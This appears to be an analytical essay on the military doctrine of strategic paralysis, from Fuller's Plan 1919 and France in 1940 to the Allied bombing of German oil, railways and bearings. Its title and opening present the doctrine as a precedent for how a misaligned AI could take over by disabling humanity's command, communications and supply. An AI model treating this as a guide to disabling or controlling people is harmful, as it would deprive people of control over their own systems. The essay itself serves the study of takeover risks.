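# Strategic Paralysis as a Model for How an AI Could Disable Its Opponents Without Destroying Them

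## What does it mean to paralyse an enemy rather than destroy it?

Strategic paralysis is a way of winning a war by making the enemy unable to act as an organised whole. The attacker mainly targets the enemy's command, communications and supply, and leaves most of its forces alone. The troops still have their weapons, but orders and fuel stop arriving and their leaders no longer know what is happening at the front. Two British officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, gave the idea its modern form after the First World War, and two US Air Force colonels, John Boyd and John Warden, developed its best-known later versions.

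The doctrine is also relevant to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effective control of the world against human wishes. Some researchers worry that misaligned AI systems, whose aims conflict with what their developers and users intend, could do this. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky counts people as defeated if they could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Two of those outcomes leave people alive. The means he describes include new weapons, such as bioweapons, but also AIs infiltrating the world's computers until they can disable or control most other people's equipment. Soldiers have spent a century working out how to disable an opponent without killing it, and have tried it in several wars, so their doctrine is the nearest military precedent for such a takeover. How good a precedent it is depends on how well the doctrine has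 worked in practice and how closely an AI would resemble an air force.

### Annihilation, attrition and paralysis

Fadok (1995) gives a fairly precise definition of paralysis in *John Boyd and John Warden*, his thesis at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Airpower Studies. He contrasts it with two older strategies described by the German historian Hans Delbrück. In a strategy of annihilation, a commander tries to end the war quickly by destroying the enemy's armed forces, usually in a decisive battle. In a strategy of attrition, the commander tries to exhaust those forces and expects the enemy's will to weaken slowly.

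Delbrück worried that readers would misunderstand attrition, and many did, taking annihilation for the strategy of the stronger side and attrition for that of the weaker. He also feared that people would think attrition meant avoiding battle altogether. He meant a strategy with two poles, battle and manoeuvre, between which the commander moves as circumstances dictate. Clausewitz's account of Frederick the Great in the Seven Years' War illustrates this. Frederick was never strong enough to overthrow the Austrian monarchy, so he conserved his army until the powers allied against him saw that the war demanded far more than they had expected, and they made peace.

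Fadok argued that paralysis is a third type of warfare. Like annihilation, it is meant to produce a quick decision, but the attacker goes around the enemy's army and strikes whatever sustains and controls it. He borrowed Fuller's division of war into physical, mental and moral spheres. The attacker disables the enemy physically and disorients it mentally, and expects its will to resist to collapse as a result. By his definition, the attacker also seeks the largest political effect from the smallest military effort, and aims to "disable rather than destroy the enemy".

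Fadok's last condition, non-lethal intent, allows explosions and deaths but requires the attacker to keep them as low as it can. A bomb that kills everyone in a headquarters still fits the definition if the purpose was to silence the headquarters. Fadok recorded in a note that another air force officer, Major Jason Barlow, disagreed. Barlow thought the difference between paralysis and annihilation depended on whether the attacker had the technology to paralyse, not on what it intended.

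Barlow's objection has some merit. An air force that tries to disable a telephone exchange with inaccurate bombs may flatten the district around it, and that would not be paralysis. Intentions are also hard to establish from outside, and governments tend to describe their own campaigns favourably. It is easier to find out how much of the enemy's force survived and whether it could still act, so it makes sense to judge paralysis by its effects, even though Fadok defined it by its purpose.

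### How old the idea is

Over two thousand years ago, in *Attack by Stratagem*, a chapter of *The Art of War*, Sunzi (also known as Sun Tzu) ranked the ways of winning a war. He thought it better to take the enemy's country "whole and intact" than to shatter it, and he said the same of an army, a regiment or a company. The best strategy is to frustrate the enemy's plans, followed by keeping the enemy from joining forces with others, then attacking its army in the field. A general should besiege walled cities only when he has no choice. Sunzi put sieges last for practical reasons. Preparing the equipment takes three months and building earth mounds against the walls takes three more, and a general who loses patience and sends his men up the walls will lose a third of them without taking the town.

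Fadok traced the roots of paralysis theory to this chapter. He quoted Thomas Cleary's translation, in which the best generals "render others' armies helpless without fighting". Lionel Giles's older translation has "breaking the enemy's resistance" instead, and the Chinese verb, *qu*, means roughly to bend someone or make them submit. An army that submits may still be able to fight, so on that reading the line describes how a war should end without implying that anyone has been disabled. The advice to attack the enemy's plans before its army is closer to what later writers meant by paralysis.

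In *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who wrote in the 1820s, defined destroying the enemy's military power as reducing it to "such a state as not to be able to prosecute the War". He added that readers should take "destroying the enemy's military power" in that sense wherever he used it. The definition doesn't require killing soldiers, and Fadok concluded that it suits paralysis as well as annihilation, although Clausewitz is known as the theorist of crushing the enemy in battle.

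If Fadok is right about that, his claim to have found a third type of warfare looks weaker, because paralysis would be a way of achieving what Clausewitz called destruction with less effort. The two would still differ in what the enemy has left afterwards. An army that has lost its tanks has to build new ones and train new crews, while an army that has lost its telephone exchange has to repair it but still has its tanks. Fadok allowed that the effects of paralysis may be short or long, as the attacker's wider strategy requires, but the attacker can't simply choose, since the duration also depends on how quickly the enemy makes repairs.

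Clausewitz is an awkward forerunner for another reason. In the same chapter he insisted that war has only one means, fighting. He knew that whole campaigns can pass with hardly any combat, and he explained this by supposing that the weaker side had compared strengths, foreseen the outcome and given way. On that account the prospect of battle still decides the campaign, whereas theorists of paralysis hope to win by going around the enemy's army. His definition is useful to them, but his view of combat gives their approach little support.

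### Command and control, nodes and centres of gravity

Three terms recur in writing on strategic paralysis, and a parcel company with a few hundred vans can illustrate them. Each morning, managers in a dispatch office look at the orders, plan the routes and send them to the drivers' phones. During the day, the drivers report back and the managers redirect them. The managers, their routines, and the phones and software that connect them to the drivers make up the company's command and control. In general, the term means the people, procedures and communications through which leaders learn what is happening and direct their forces. The formal American definition, which Wikipedia's *Command and control* quotes, is narrower and covers only a commander's authority and direction over assigned forces. The wider definition is more useful for discussing paralysis, because an attacker who cannot take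 away a commander's authority may still be able to cut the commander's telephone line.

A node is a single point that much of a system's activity passes through. The company's nodes include the sorting hub where every parcel changes vans, the fuel depot, and the dispatch office's only internet connection. A saboteur who wanted to halt deliveries could attack these and leave all the vans alone.

The centre of gravity is the part the rest most depends on, so losing it does disproportionate harm. Most people would name the sorting hub, but a dispatcher might name the dispatch office, and the accountant might name the contract with one large retailer that pays for everything else. Each answer is defensible. Clausewitz, in a passage reproduced on The Forge, an Australian defence website, called the centre of gravity "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends". The US Department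 of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) gives a looser official definition, the source of power behind an enemy's "moral or physical strength, freedom of action, or will to act", which could be an army, a capital city, a ruler or a religion.

Military planners argue over what an enemy's centre of gravity is, and Mitchell (2026), in *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?*, thinks they should stop. The concept remains in the doctrine of the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Israel and NATO. Recent American planning doctrine lists twelve characteristics of a centre of gravity, among them that it exists at every level of war and that it can shift between phases. By Mitchell's account, planners often fail to agree on one, settle on something, and then ignore it in the plan. He traces the problem to changes since Napoleon's time, when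 weapons had a short range and supplies moved by horse, so a country's strength was visibly concentrated in one army or a few. Railways, radio, aircraft and later satellites and computer networks spread that strength over many places, and an advanced military may now have no single centre.

Mitchell argues from the general history of warfare and from planners' frustration, and he does not examine any campaign that went wrong because someone looked for a single centre. He still looks for weak points, but he suggests finding them by listing what the enemy can do, what it needs in order to do it, and which of those needs are exposed. That is probably all that paralysis requires. The saboteur does not have to decide whether the hub or the dispatch office matters more if he can shut both on the same morning, though he does have to worry if the company has forty small hubs.

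### Three tests

Someone who plans to paralyse an enemy is relying on a chain of cause and effect. Fadok borrowed from the political scientist Robert Pape a simple way of laying the chain out, as target, mechanism and result. The attacker strikes something, expects the strike to set off some process inside the enemy, and expects that process to deliver the political outcome. Pape's scheme is for taking theories apart, but it turns easily into questions about what happened in a given war:

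- Did the attacker hit the targets?
- Did the organisation stop functioning?
- Did the attacker get the result it wanted?

The questions apply equally well to a bombing campaign, an invasion or a cyber attack, so a reader can use them to compare cases that otherwise have little in common.

The US Department of Defense treats battle damage assessment as an estimate with three components: physical damage, functional damage, and an assessment of the target system. Roughly, analysts ask whether the bomb wrecked the building, whether the thing in the building still works, and whether the larger network it belongs to still works. The last two are worth distinguishing because a telephone network can keep working after it loses a switchboard. None of the three components covers whether the enemy then did what the attacker wanted.

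Suppose a rival wants to buy the parcel company cheaply and pays a saboteur to bring it to a halt. The saboteur cuts the power to the dispatch office. If the managers still work there, the attack has hit its target, but deliveries may continue anyway. The drivers know their rounds, the managers work from home, and somebody hires a generator by lunchtime. Disabling one part of an organisation may not stop the rest, because people who have lost their instructions often have a fair idea of what they would have been.

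Stopping is also a matter of degree and duration. Half the parcels may still arrive, or all of them may arrive two days late. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker's purpose. A rival who only wants to win one large order on Thursday needs the company stopped on Thursday, while one who wants to own it may need it stopped for months. Similarly, a six-hour blackout could be a success for an army that has to cross a river tonight but a waste of effort for one that has to bring down a government.

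Now suppose that deliveries stop completely for a month. The owner may still refuse to sell, because she is angry or because a bank lends her money. Clausewitz separated three things that an attacker has to deal with: the enemy's military power, its country and its will. Even when the army is broken and the country occupied, he wrote, the war is not over until the government signs a peace or the people submit. Paralysis adds another difficulty, because somebody has to be able to sign. If the saboteur has cut the owner off from her managers, lawyers and bank, she cannot sell the company even if she wants to. Similarly, a government that has lost contact with its troops cannot tell them to stop fighting.

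An opponent can also give in without being paralysed. The owner may sell on the morning after the first power cut, with every van still running, because she expects worse to follow. Clausewitz thought wars normally ended this way. He pointed to the many treaties made before either side was disarmed, and argued that a government settles while it can still fight because success has come to look improbable or would take too great a sacrifice. Such a victory is poor evidence that paralysis works, because the enemy gave up out of fear or to avoid further sacrifice. Most attackers do several things at once, bombing headquarters while also destroying tanks and threatening worse, so it takes some care afterwards to work out which of these made the enemy give up.

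## How did the idea arise between the two world wars?

By the end of 1914 the armies on the Western Front had dug a line of trenches from Switzerland to the English Channel. Their generals had expected to win by going around the enemy's flank, but the line left no flank to go around, so they had to attack straight ahead into barbed wire and machine guns. The Allies shelled the wire for days to clear it, which showed the Germans where the attack would come and gave them time to bring up reserves. The shells also broke up the ground so badly that the attackers struggled to move supplies across it. At the Third Battle of Ypres in 1917, the British took about three months to advance a few miles and lost, by Fuller's count, a quarter of a million men.

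Most of the people who developed the theory of strategic paralysis had served in the First World War and did not want to fight another like it. Some hoped to get past the trenches in tanks, and others in aircraft.

### Plan 1919

On 20 November 1917 the British attacked near Cambrai with 476 tanks and no preliminary bombardment. *John Frederick Charles Fuller*, a biographical chapter in the book *Generals*, recounts that they had gained five miles in places by mid-afternoon. A British officer who went forward to question prisoners found them terrified, with "no chain of command and no orders". Fuller, the staff officer who devised the Tank Corps' tactics, began making notes at its headquarters that morning on how tanks could win the war. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and drove the British back in places. The British had used all their tanks on the first day and had no reserve,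 as Fuller had warned.

The German offensive of spring 1918 gave Fuller a second example of paralysis, this time among the Allies. Venable (2020) writes in *Paralysis in Peer Conflict* that Fuller concluded the Allies had retreated mainly because their leaders had become paralysed. Venable doubts that the offensive was a good model, because the Germans lost 239,000 men, only 9,000 fewer than the British and French, and ended up with a longer front that was harder to defend.

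Fuller's plan reached the War Office in May 1918 and later became known as Plan 1919. He compared an army to a body, with its headquarters as the brain and its supply troops as the stomach, and proposed to attack the brain first. The National Interest's *Germany Almost Became The Victim of the World's First Blitzkrieg* (2019) reports that Fuller wanted 5,000 tanks and set aside 800 fast medium ones for the opening blow. They would cross the German trenches at night or under smoke, without stopping to fight, and make for the headquarters of the divisions, corps and armies behind. He reckoned that German army headquarters lay eighteen miles behind the front on average, so a tank travelling at 20 miles an hour could reach one in about an hour if nothing held it up.

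Meanwhile, aircraft would bomb the supply centres and road junctions. Fuller wanted them to leave the signal lines alone because he expected frightened staff officers to use the lines to alarm one another. He reasoned that "bad news confuses, confusion stimulates panic".

The main attack would begin only then, with about 2,600 heavy tanks and 400 medium ones, supported by infantry and artillery, attacking along 90 miles of front and pushing through to the German guns. The remaining 1,200 medium tanks would lead the pursuit, with cavalry and infantry in lorries, to stop the Germans from forming a new line. Fuller wrote that the attackers should destroy command "not after the enemy's personnel has been disorganised ...". The National Interest reverses this sequence, putting the breakthrough before the raid on the headquarters, which would have been the conventional order.

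Fuller expected the German infantry to give way even though it would still have most of its men and guns when the main attack arrived. The men in the first trench seldom stopped a big attack by themselves. Troops further back did so by counter-attacking, and someone at a headquarters had to judge which attack was serious, send reserves to it and find them ammunition. Without a working headquarters, each unit would fight alone until the attackers went round it. Shortly after the war, Fuller compared this to a boxer paralysing his opponent's brain, which would make the opponent's muscles useless. He thought an army in that condition would either stand still or, more probably, panic.

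Germany signed an armistice in November 1918, so nobody tried the plan. It depended on a tank that did not exist. History of War's *Medium D tank* says that Fuller needed a tank that could do 20 miles an hour, almost three times as fast as any British tank of the time. The National Interest guesses that breakdowns would soon have cut the 5,000 tanks to 500, and points out that their crews had no radio link to the infantry and artillery. Childs (1996), in *British Tanks 1915-18, Manufacture & Employment*, adds that the tanks of 1918 could not cross more than a small stream unaided and needed tons of spare parts. He also argues that Fuller's plan was not original, since such schemes were common among senior officers by 1918.

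The comparison between an army and a body is also weak, because a boxer has only one brain, while a colonel can take over when a general is captured. Fuller didn't claim that the method would work forever. He expected the staffs to move into tanks, after which fleets of tanks would fight each other much as ships do.

### Liddell Hart's case for paralysing, not killing

Fuller had written a plan for one army on one front, and Basil Liddell Hart turned the idea into general advice. In *Paris, or the Future of War* (1925), he took the story of Paris killing Achilles with an arrow in the heel as a pattern for future wars, arguing that a nation should look for the enemy's weak spot and leave the strong parts alone. He thought a swift enough air attack could paralyse a country's "nerve system" within hours or days.

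His best-known statement is in *Strategy*, which he kept revising until after the Second World War. A strategist, he wrote, "should think in terms of paralysing, not of killing". In a passage Fadok quotes at length, he applied this to soldiers, commanders and governments. Killing a soldier removes one man, but a soldier who has lost his nerve can infect others with panic. If the enemy's commander loses his nerve, all his troops may become useless, however well they could fight. Pressure on a government may cancel out all the country's resources, "so that the sword drops from a paralysed hand".

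Venable thinks this sounds compelling but has little support. Panic does spread, and the prisoners at Cambrai are an example. But frightened men can recover, and the German army at Cambrai was ready to attack again within ten days. Liddell Hart gave no way of working out how many men must panic before an army fails, or how long they will stay frightened. His second and third levels also need something different from the first. A commander can be badly shaken and still have a competent deputy, and a government can feel intense pressure and decide that surrender would be worse.

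### Four theories of bombing

Airmen could reach a country's cities without fighting through its army, and several of them promised quick victories. Historians often treat them as one school because they all wanted long-range bombers, but the airmen disagreed about how bombing would affect civilians.

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. He believed that nothing could reliably stop bombers, so the attacker should first destroy the enemy's aircraft on the ground and then drop explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on its cities. He expected terrified civilians to rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had finished mobilising. This assumes that bombed civilians turn against their government, and that the government gives in or falls. A year before Douhet's book, in a forecast of future war, Fuller had imagined tanks spraying gas over the enemy's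 frontier towns, killing everyone there, to make the population accept the attacker's terms. Neither scheme fits Fadok's definition of paralysis, because both rely on killing to persuade the enemy.

Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, also wanted bombing to damage morale, but he expected frightened civilians to stay away from work and so weaken the war effort, whereas Douhet expected them to overthrow their government. In a memorandum of 1928 he proposed "to paralyse from the very outset" the enemy's munitions production, and to stop its transport. He thought it wrong to bomb a city merely to terrify the people in it, but legitimate to frighten munitions workers away from their factories or dockers away from a ship. Shortly after the First World War Trenchard had claimed that the moral effect of bombing was twenty times the material effect, and Venable points out that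 he had no evidence for the figure. He had little experience to draw on, since German air raids killed only about 1,400 people in Britain during the whole war.

In the United States, Brigadier General Billy Mitchell argued that the enemy's main army was "a false objective" and that the real objectives were its "vital centers", the places that allow a country to make war, including factories, transport, fuel, farms and people's homes. He put more weight than Douhet or Trenchard on physical means, and expected a country that had lost these places to be unable to continue, whatever its people felt. He was vague about which mattered most, and his list was so long that a bomber force following it could end up attacking nearly everything.

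Instructors at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School, in Alabama, tried to shorten the list of bombing targets. In the 1930s they developed what historians call the industrial web theory. They reasoned that a modern economy is a web of specialised firms that depend on one another, so destroying a few well-chosen parts should make the whole economy collapse. They often cited a 1936 flood in Pittsburgh that stopped a factory making a particular spring for aircraft propellers, which held up aircraft production across the country. They argued that accurate bombers could cause the same kind of disruption deliberately by attacking electric power, railways, oil or the production of some small component that everybody needed.

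In this theory, the economy behaves rather like a machine. The instructors assumed that factories would have few spare stocks, that engineers would find no substitutes, and that repairs would be slower than the bombing. They knew little about foreign economies and worked largely from American examples, so they also assumed that an enemy's industry was as tightly connected as their own. Only the last step, the government's decision to make peace, depended on human feelings. Allied air forces later tested much of this theory on Germany and Japan.

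John Slessor, another Royal Air Force officer, doubted that most countries had a single centre that bombers could knock out, except possibly Britain, which had London. According to Venable, he turned back to the battlefield. He wanted to disrupt railways as far behind the front as possible, and to destroy an army's headquarters at a critical moment and cut its cables, which he called its nerves. Fuller's plan was similar, but it used tanks instead of aircraft and did not call for cutting the telephone lines.

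Slessor had a chance to try the idea in Italy in 1944, as deputy commander of the Allied air forces in the Mediterranean. Months of attacks on German supply routes did not force the Germans to leave their defensive line south of Rome. The Allies broke through with a ground attack in May, after large reinforcements had arrived and the weather had improved. Slessor's colleagues said their air forces had virtually paralysed the Germans. Venable accepts that the bombing slowed the German army, but not that it explains the breakthrough.

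### France in 1940

The tank theorists seemed to have better evidence. On 10 May 1940 Germany invaded the Low Countries, and the best French and British armies moved north into Belgium to meet the attack. The main German tank force came through the wooded Ardennes hills, further south. On 13 May it crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and two other places.

That evening, gunners supporting the French 55th Infantry Division heard that German tanks had reached Bulson, a village behind the front. They fled, and much of the division went with them, though no German tank had yet crossed the river. German aircraft had bombed the sector for most of the day and cut its telephone lines, so officers couldn't easily check the rumour. The episode illustrates Liddell Hart's idea very well. The divisional commander had fresh troops and tanks for a counter-attack that night, but he waited for written orders.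 When his men finally attacked the next morning, they ran into German tanks.

The trouble soon reached the high command. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, wept when he told colleagues that the Germans had broken through at Sedan. The supreme commander, Maurice Gamelin, worked in a château outside Paris that had no radio, so he relied on telephones and couriers, and his orders were often out of date when they arrived. On 19 May the prime minister replaced him with Maxime Weygand, who suspended the counter-attack Gamelin had just ordered until he could see the situation for himself. German tanks reached the Channel the next day and cut off the armies in Belgium. The historian Marc Bloch, who managed fuel supplies for one of those armies, wrote soon afterwards that officers at French headquarters had gone on thinking at the speed of the previous war.

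French command therefore did stop working properly for about two weeks, and Germany got what it wanted when France signed an armistice on 22 June. It is less clear that the Germans hit the targets Fuller had in mind. Their aircraft bombed airfields, railways and telephone lines, but their tanks headed for the sea and mostly drove past the headquarters. The French staffs failed largely because their orders could not keep up with events.

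The paralysis also wore off. By early June Weygand had formed a new line on the rivers Somme and Aisne, and many units there fought hard when the Germans attacked. They lost partly because they were badly outnumbered, since the Germans had already trapped and defeated the best Allied armies in the north. Paralysis helped the Germans do that, but France fell because of the loss of those armies, which a strategist of annihilation would also have wanted.

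### Did the Germans plan it?

Many later writers, including Boyd, treated 1940 as a model of how to win by paralysis, and called the method blitzkrieg, or lightning war. Heinz Guderian, who led the tanks at Sedan, had read Fuller, and The National Interest concludes that the Germans had carried out Plan 1919 themselves.

The German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser disagrees in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*. He argues that the German army had no blitzkrieg doctrine in 1940, that its leaders feared a long war, and that the Ardennes plan was a desperate gamble that succeeded beyond their expectations. Only ten of the army's divisions were armoured, and most of the others marched on foot and used horses to pull their supplies. The German generals' behaviour supports him. On 17 May Guderian's superiors, worried about his exposed flanks, ordered him to halt. He offered to resign, and they let him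 continue with what they agreed to call a reconnaissance in force. Commanders who were trying to paralyse the French would have had little reason to stop Guderian.

In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson argues that the other version took hold because Boyd and his followers got much of their history from Liddell Hart and from German generals who had reputations to protect. Liddell Hart also had a stake in the story. After the war he asked Guderian to credit him in the English edition of Guderian's memoirs, and Guderian added a paragraph that is not in the German edition. Venable objects more broadly that most campaigns cited as examples of paralysis depended on killing many soldiers and destroying much equipment. She also cites the historian Ernest May, who attributed the defeat largely to the Allies' failure to foresee an attack through the Ardennes.

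Frieser and Robinson are probably right about the doctrine, but the paralysis could still have been real. An attacker can disorganise an enemy without setting out to, and accounts from French headquarters describe men who had lost control of their armies. The dispute does weaken the idea that an attacker can produce this effect on demand. The Germans tried again in June 1941, against the Soviet Union. They broke through faster and on a larger scale, and took about three million prisoners by the end of the year. Soviet command broke down badly in the first weeks, but the government raised new armies and counter-attacked outside Moscow in December.

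## Did bombing key industries make Germany and Japan collapse?

In August 1941, four American air officers who had taught at the Air Corps Tactical School drew up a plan to defeat Germany by bombing it. They used the school's industrial web theory to choose targets. Their plan, AWPD-1, became *Victory Plan (Part B)*, the air section of the US Army's estimate of what it would need to win the war.

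The planners listed 154 targets: 50 power and switching stations, 47 points on the railways and waterways, 27 synthetic oil plants, and 30 factories that assembled aircraft or produced aluminium and magnesium. They expected the loss of 50 power stations to remove about 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity. They thought this loss, combined with the attacks on oil and transport, would probably "cause the collapse of the German military and civil establishment". They considered an invasion unlikely within three years, and perhaps unnecessary if the bombing worked. They were more cautious about attacking civilians, since bombing a city too early might stiffen resistance, and they proposed to save an all-out attack on Berlin until morale was already cracking.

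The planners also estimated how many bombers they needed. From 20,000 feet, an American bombardier had about a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting a target 100 feet square with one bomb, so they allowed 220 aircraft for a good chance of one hit. British experience suggested that aiming errors were 2.25 times as large in combat as on the practice range. Since a bomb can miss in two directions, they squared that figure and multiplied the force by five, giving roughly 1,100 flights per target. They assumed that one hit would be enough, because the same plane's other bombs would probably land close by, and that they had to smash each target only once in six months, with an occasional smaller raid to prevent repairs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Prescient Planners of AWPD-1*, they expected the full offensive to begin in April 1944 and to finish the list by September.

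Most of what is known about the results of the bombing comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a commission of civilians and servicemen that followed the Allied armies into Germany. Its staff inspected several hundred plants and cities, collected German records and questioned thousands of people, including the armaments minister, Albert Speer. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory and published quickly, so later historians have corrected some of their findings. Carl Spaatz, who had commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, supposedly refused to read the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008).

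### Ball bearings

Engines, guns and vehicles all need ball bearings, which reduce friction between moving parts. In 1943 about half of Germany's supply came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The Tactical School's instructors had hoped to find this kind of target.

On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 did not return. The raid cut the town's September output to 35 per cent of its earlier level. When 228 bombers went back on 14 October, beyond the range of their fighter escort, the Germans destroyed 62 and damaged another 138. The Americans could not sustain such losses and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

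The Germans used the pause in the attacks to restore bearing production. The government gave one official priority for workers and materials, and he spread production over other sites. Most of the machine tools had survived, even in buildings that were destroyed. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. The Americans later resumed the attacks, but output had recovered by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the campaign had any measurable effect on essential war production.

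### Substitutes, stocks and slack

German arms output kept rising into 1944 despite the bombing. The Survey attributed this mainly to the slack in Germany's economy at the start of the war. Because Hitler had planned for short wars, many factories worked a single shift, and shops and households held large stocks. After the defeat at Moscow, the government called for all-out production, and arms output tripled under Speer. Factories could often replace a destroyed machine with an idle one.

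Adam Tooze disputes part of this in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), arguing that Germany had mobilised harder than the Survey concluded and that British raids on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of arms production for months. If he is right, bombing held back arms production more before 1944 than the rising totals suggest, although it did not reduce output.

According to *Economic warfare*, a VoxEU column (Harrison, 2019), the economist Mançur Olson argued more generally that no particular good is essential, because people can usually meet essential uses in many ways. He criticised planners who assumed that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so that a country that loses two-thirds of its bearings would also lose two-thirds of its tanks.

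Suppose a country makes 100 crates of bearings a month. Weapons factories need 40 of them. Other army suppliers use 30 in machines that could run on simpler parts after three months of redesign, and civilian firms use the last 30. Warehouses hold another 150 crates. A raid cuts output to 35 crates a month, and repairs then add 10 each month. The government stops supplying civilian firms, which cuts the requirement to 70 crates, and covers the shortfall from the warehouses. This takes 35 crates in the first month, 25 in the second and 15 in the third. By the fourth month, the redesign has cut the requirement to 40 crates, and output has recovered to 65. The weapons factories have received all the bearings they needed throughout, and half the stock is left.

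If the bombers instead come back whenever repairs make progress and hold output at 10 crates, the warehouses have to supply 60 crates a month and are empty halfway through the third month. Even after the redesign, the weapons factories get 10 crates when they need 40. The country has the same substitutes as before but not enough time to use them.

Olson's argument is therefore strongest when the attacker strikes once and leaves. It is weaker when the lost good is hard to replace. When Japan overran South-East Asia in 1942, the United States lost almost all its natural rubber and had no satisfactory replacement for it in tyres. American industry eventually made synthetic rubber on a large scale, but the shortage hampered the armed forces in the meantime.

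### Oil

American bombers began a sustained attack on Germany's synthetic oil plants, almost its only source of aviation fuel, on 12 May 1944. The plants' total fuel output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September.

The Germans tried what had worked for bearings. They appointed another official with overriding priority, who put as many as 350,000 people to work on repairs, dispersal and new underground plants. But engineers could not easily split a vast, complicated oil plant into workshops, and the bombers kept returning. Bombing stopped Leuna, the largest plant, on 12 May, but it was partly working again ten days later. The bombers hit it again on 28 May, and by early July it had recovered to 75 per cent of capacity. Bombing shut it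 twice more that month, and further attacks kept it closed for most of the time from late July to October.

Over the following year, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times with 6,552 bomber flights, six times as many as the planners of 1941 had allowed for a target. Leuna's output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. The plant received 18,328 tons of bombs, one and a half times as much as Schweinfurt.

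Fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force further cut pilot training, which it had already shortened. In December 1944 the army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies, and many tank units ran out. Early the next year, Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks on the Vistula that had no petrol. The raids also hurt explosives production, which the bombers had not targeted, because the same plants made most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen. By the end of the war the Germans were filling out their shells with rock salt.

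The comparison with bearings is not entirely fair, because the bomber force had grown so much in between. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in all of 1943 and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944. The Survey warned that a target that gave poor results in 1943 might have given good ones a year later, simply because the attack would have been heavier.

By then the Allied bombers also had much less to fear from German fighters, because the Americans had got long-range escort fighters in the winter of 1943–44 and sent them to seek out the German ones. The Americans claimed to have destroyed about 3,450 German fighters in three months, and the Germans could not replace their experienced pilots. Bombing the aircraft factories had not caused the change, since the German air force accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, against 15,596 in 1942. So the campaign that came closest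 to paralysing the German army depended on an earlier battle of attrition.

### Railways, canals and electricity

From September 1944 the Allies bombed railway yards, bridges and canals across western Germany. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in August to 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the first week of March, after which nobody kept useful figures. Bombers also cut the main canals between the Ruhr and the rest of the country. The economy ran on coal, which could no longer leave the Ruhr in large quantities. Total output held up through November, then fell in nearly every industry until the end of the war.

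The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". Alfred Mierzejewski's later study of the German railways reached much the same conclusion. Most of Germany's methods of coping with earlier raids depended on trains. A firm that had spread its work over ten villages had to carry parts between them, and a factory could not use a stockpile that could not be delivered. The attacks took longer to affect the army, whose trains had priority over all others. Troops for the Ardennes offensive still travelled by rail three months after the heavy attacks began. The Soviet advance in January 1945 also contributed to the collapse by taking the coalfields of Upper Silesia.

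Electricity had the most targets on the 1941 list, and *Requirements for Air Ascendancy Tab B European Theatre*, part of the 1942 plan, still predicted that the loss of 37 power targets would largely halt industry. But the Allies made only isolated raids on Germany's power system, partly because they came to think the Germans could switch power from one region to another.

The Survey concluded that not targeting Germany's electric power system was a mistake. German officials had privately worried that the enemy would discover how vulnerable the system was. The 45 largest stations had almost 40 per cent of generating capacity, close to the 1941 estimate, and would have been slow to repair. The case is reasonable but untested, and before August 1943 an analyst could have made a similar one for ball bearings. Griffith, who studied attacks on electrical systems, notes that American airmen have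 regarded power as a critical target in every war since, and that attacks on it have repeatedly failed.

### Morale

Douhet had predicted that bombing would cause revolt, and Trenchard had predicted absenteeism. The Survey questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found little of either, though the raids lowered morale. People lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and most of all they wanted the war to end. In 1944 the police arrested about one German in a thousand for a political offence. But absenteeism rose noticeably only in the late stages of the war, and people generally kept working as long as they had something to work with. The Survey attributed much of this persistence to the power of a police state.

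The British raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 came closest to what Douhet had imagined. They destroyed about a third of the city's houses, and Speer told Hitler that more attacks like them might soon end the war. The Royal Air Force then wrecked most of Germany's large cities, but no later raid caused the same shock. Factories in the bombed cities generally recovered within a few weeks, because most were on the outskirts.

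The 1941 planners' warning that bombing might stiffen resistance doesn't fit these findings well either. Frightened and disillusioned people obeyed the government because they saw no safe alternative.

### Japan

Japan had to import nearly all its oil and much of its iron ore, so it depended on merchant ships. Submarines did more than half the damage to its merchant fleet, and aircraft and mines most of the rest. By the end of the war, little more than a tenth of the original tonnage was still usable, and no oil had arrived since April 1945. The Survey estimated that the blockade alone would have cut war production by 40 to 50 per cent by August 1945.

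The firebombing began in earnest on 9 March 1945, when American bombers burned fifteen square miles of Tokyo in a night. They went on to destroy about 40 per cent of the built-up area of 66 cities. The raids added to the economic damage, but much of the destruction fell on plants that already lacked materials, such as refineries without oil. The raids had a greater effect on morale. The share of Japanese who doubted they could win rose from 19 per cent in March to 68 per cent just before the surrender. Even so, the Survey thought most people would have gone on passively if the Emperor had ordered it.

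The atomic bombs of 6 and 9 August killed about 100,000 people by the Survey's count, though later estimates are higher. The Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August, which ended Japan's hope that Moscow would mediate. Japan's six most senior leaders remained divided three to three over whether to demand conditions. The prime minister used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who chose surrender.

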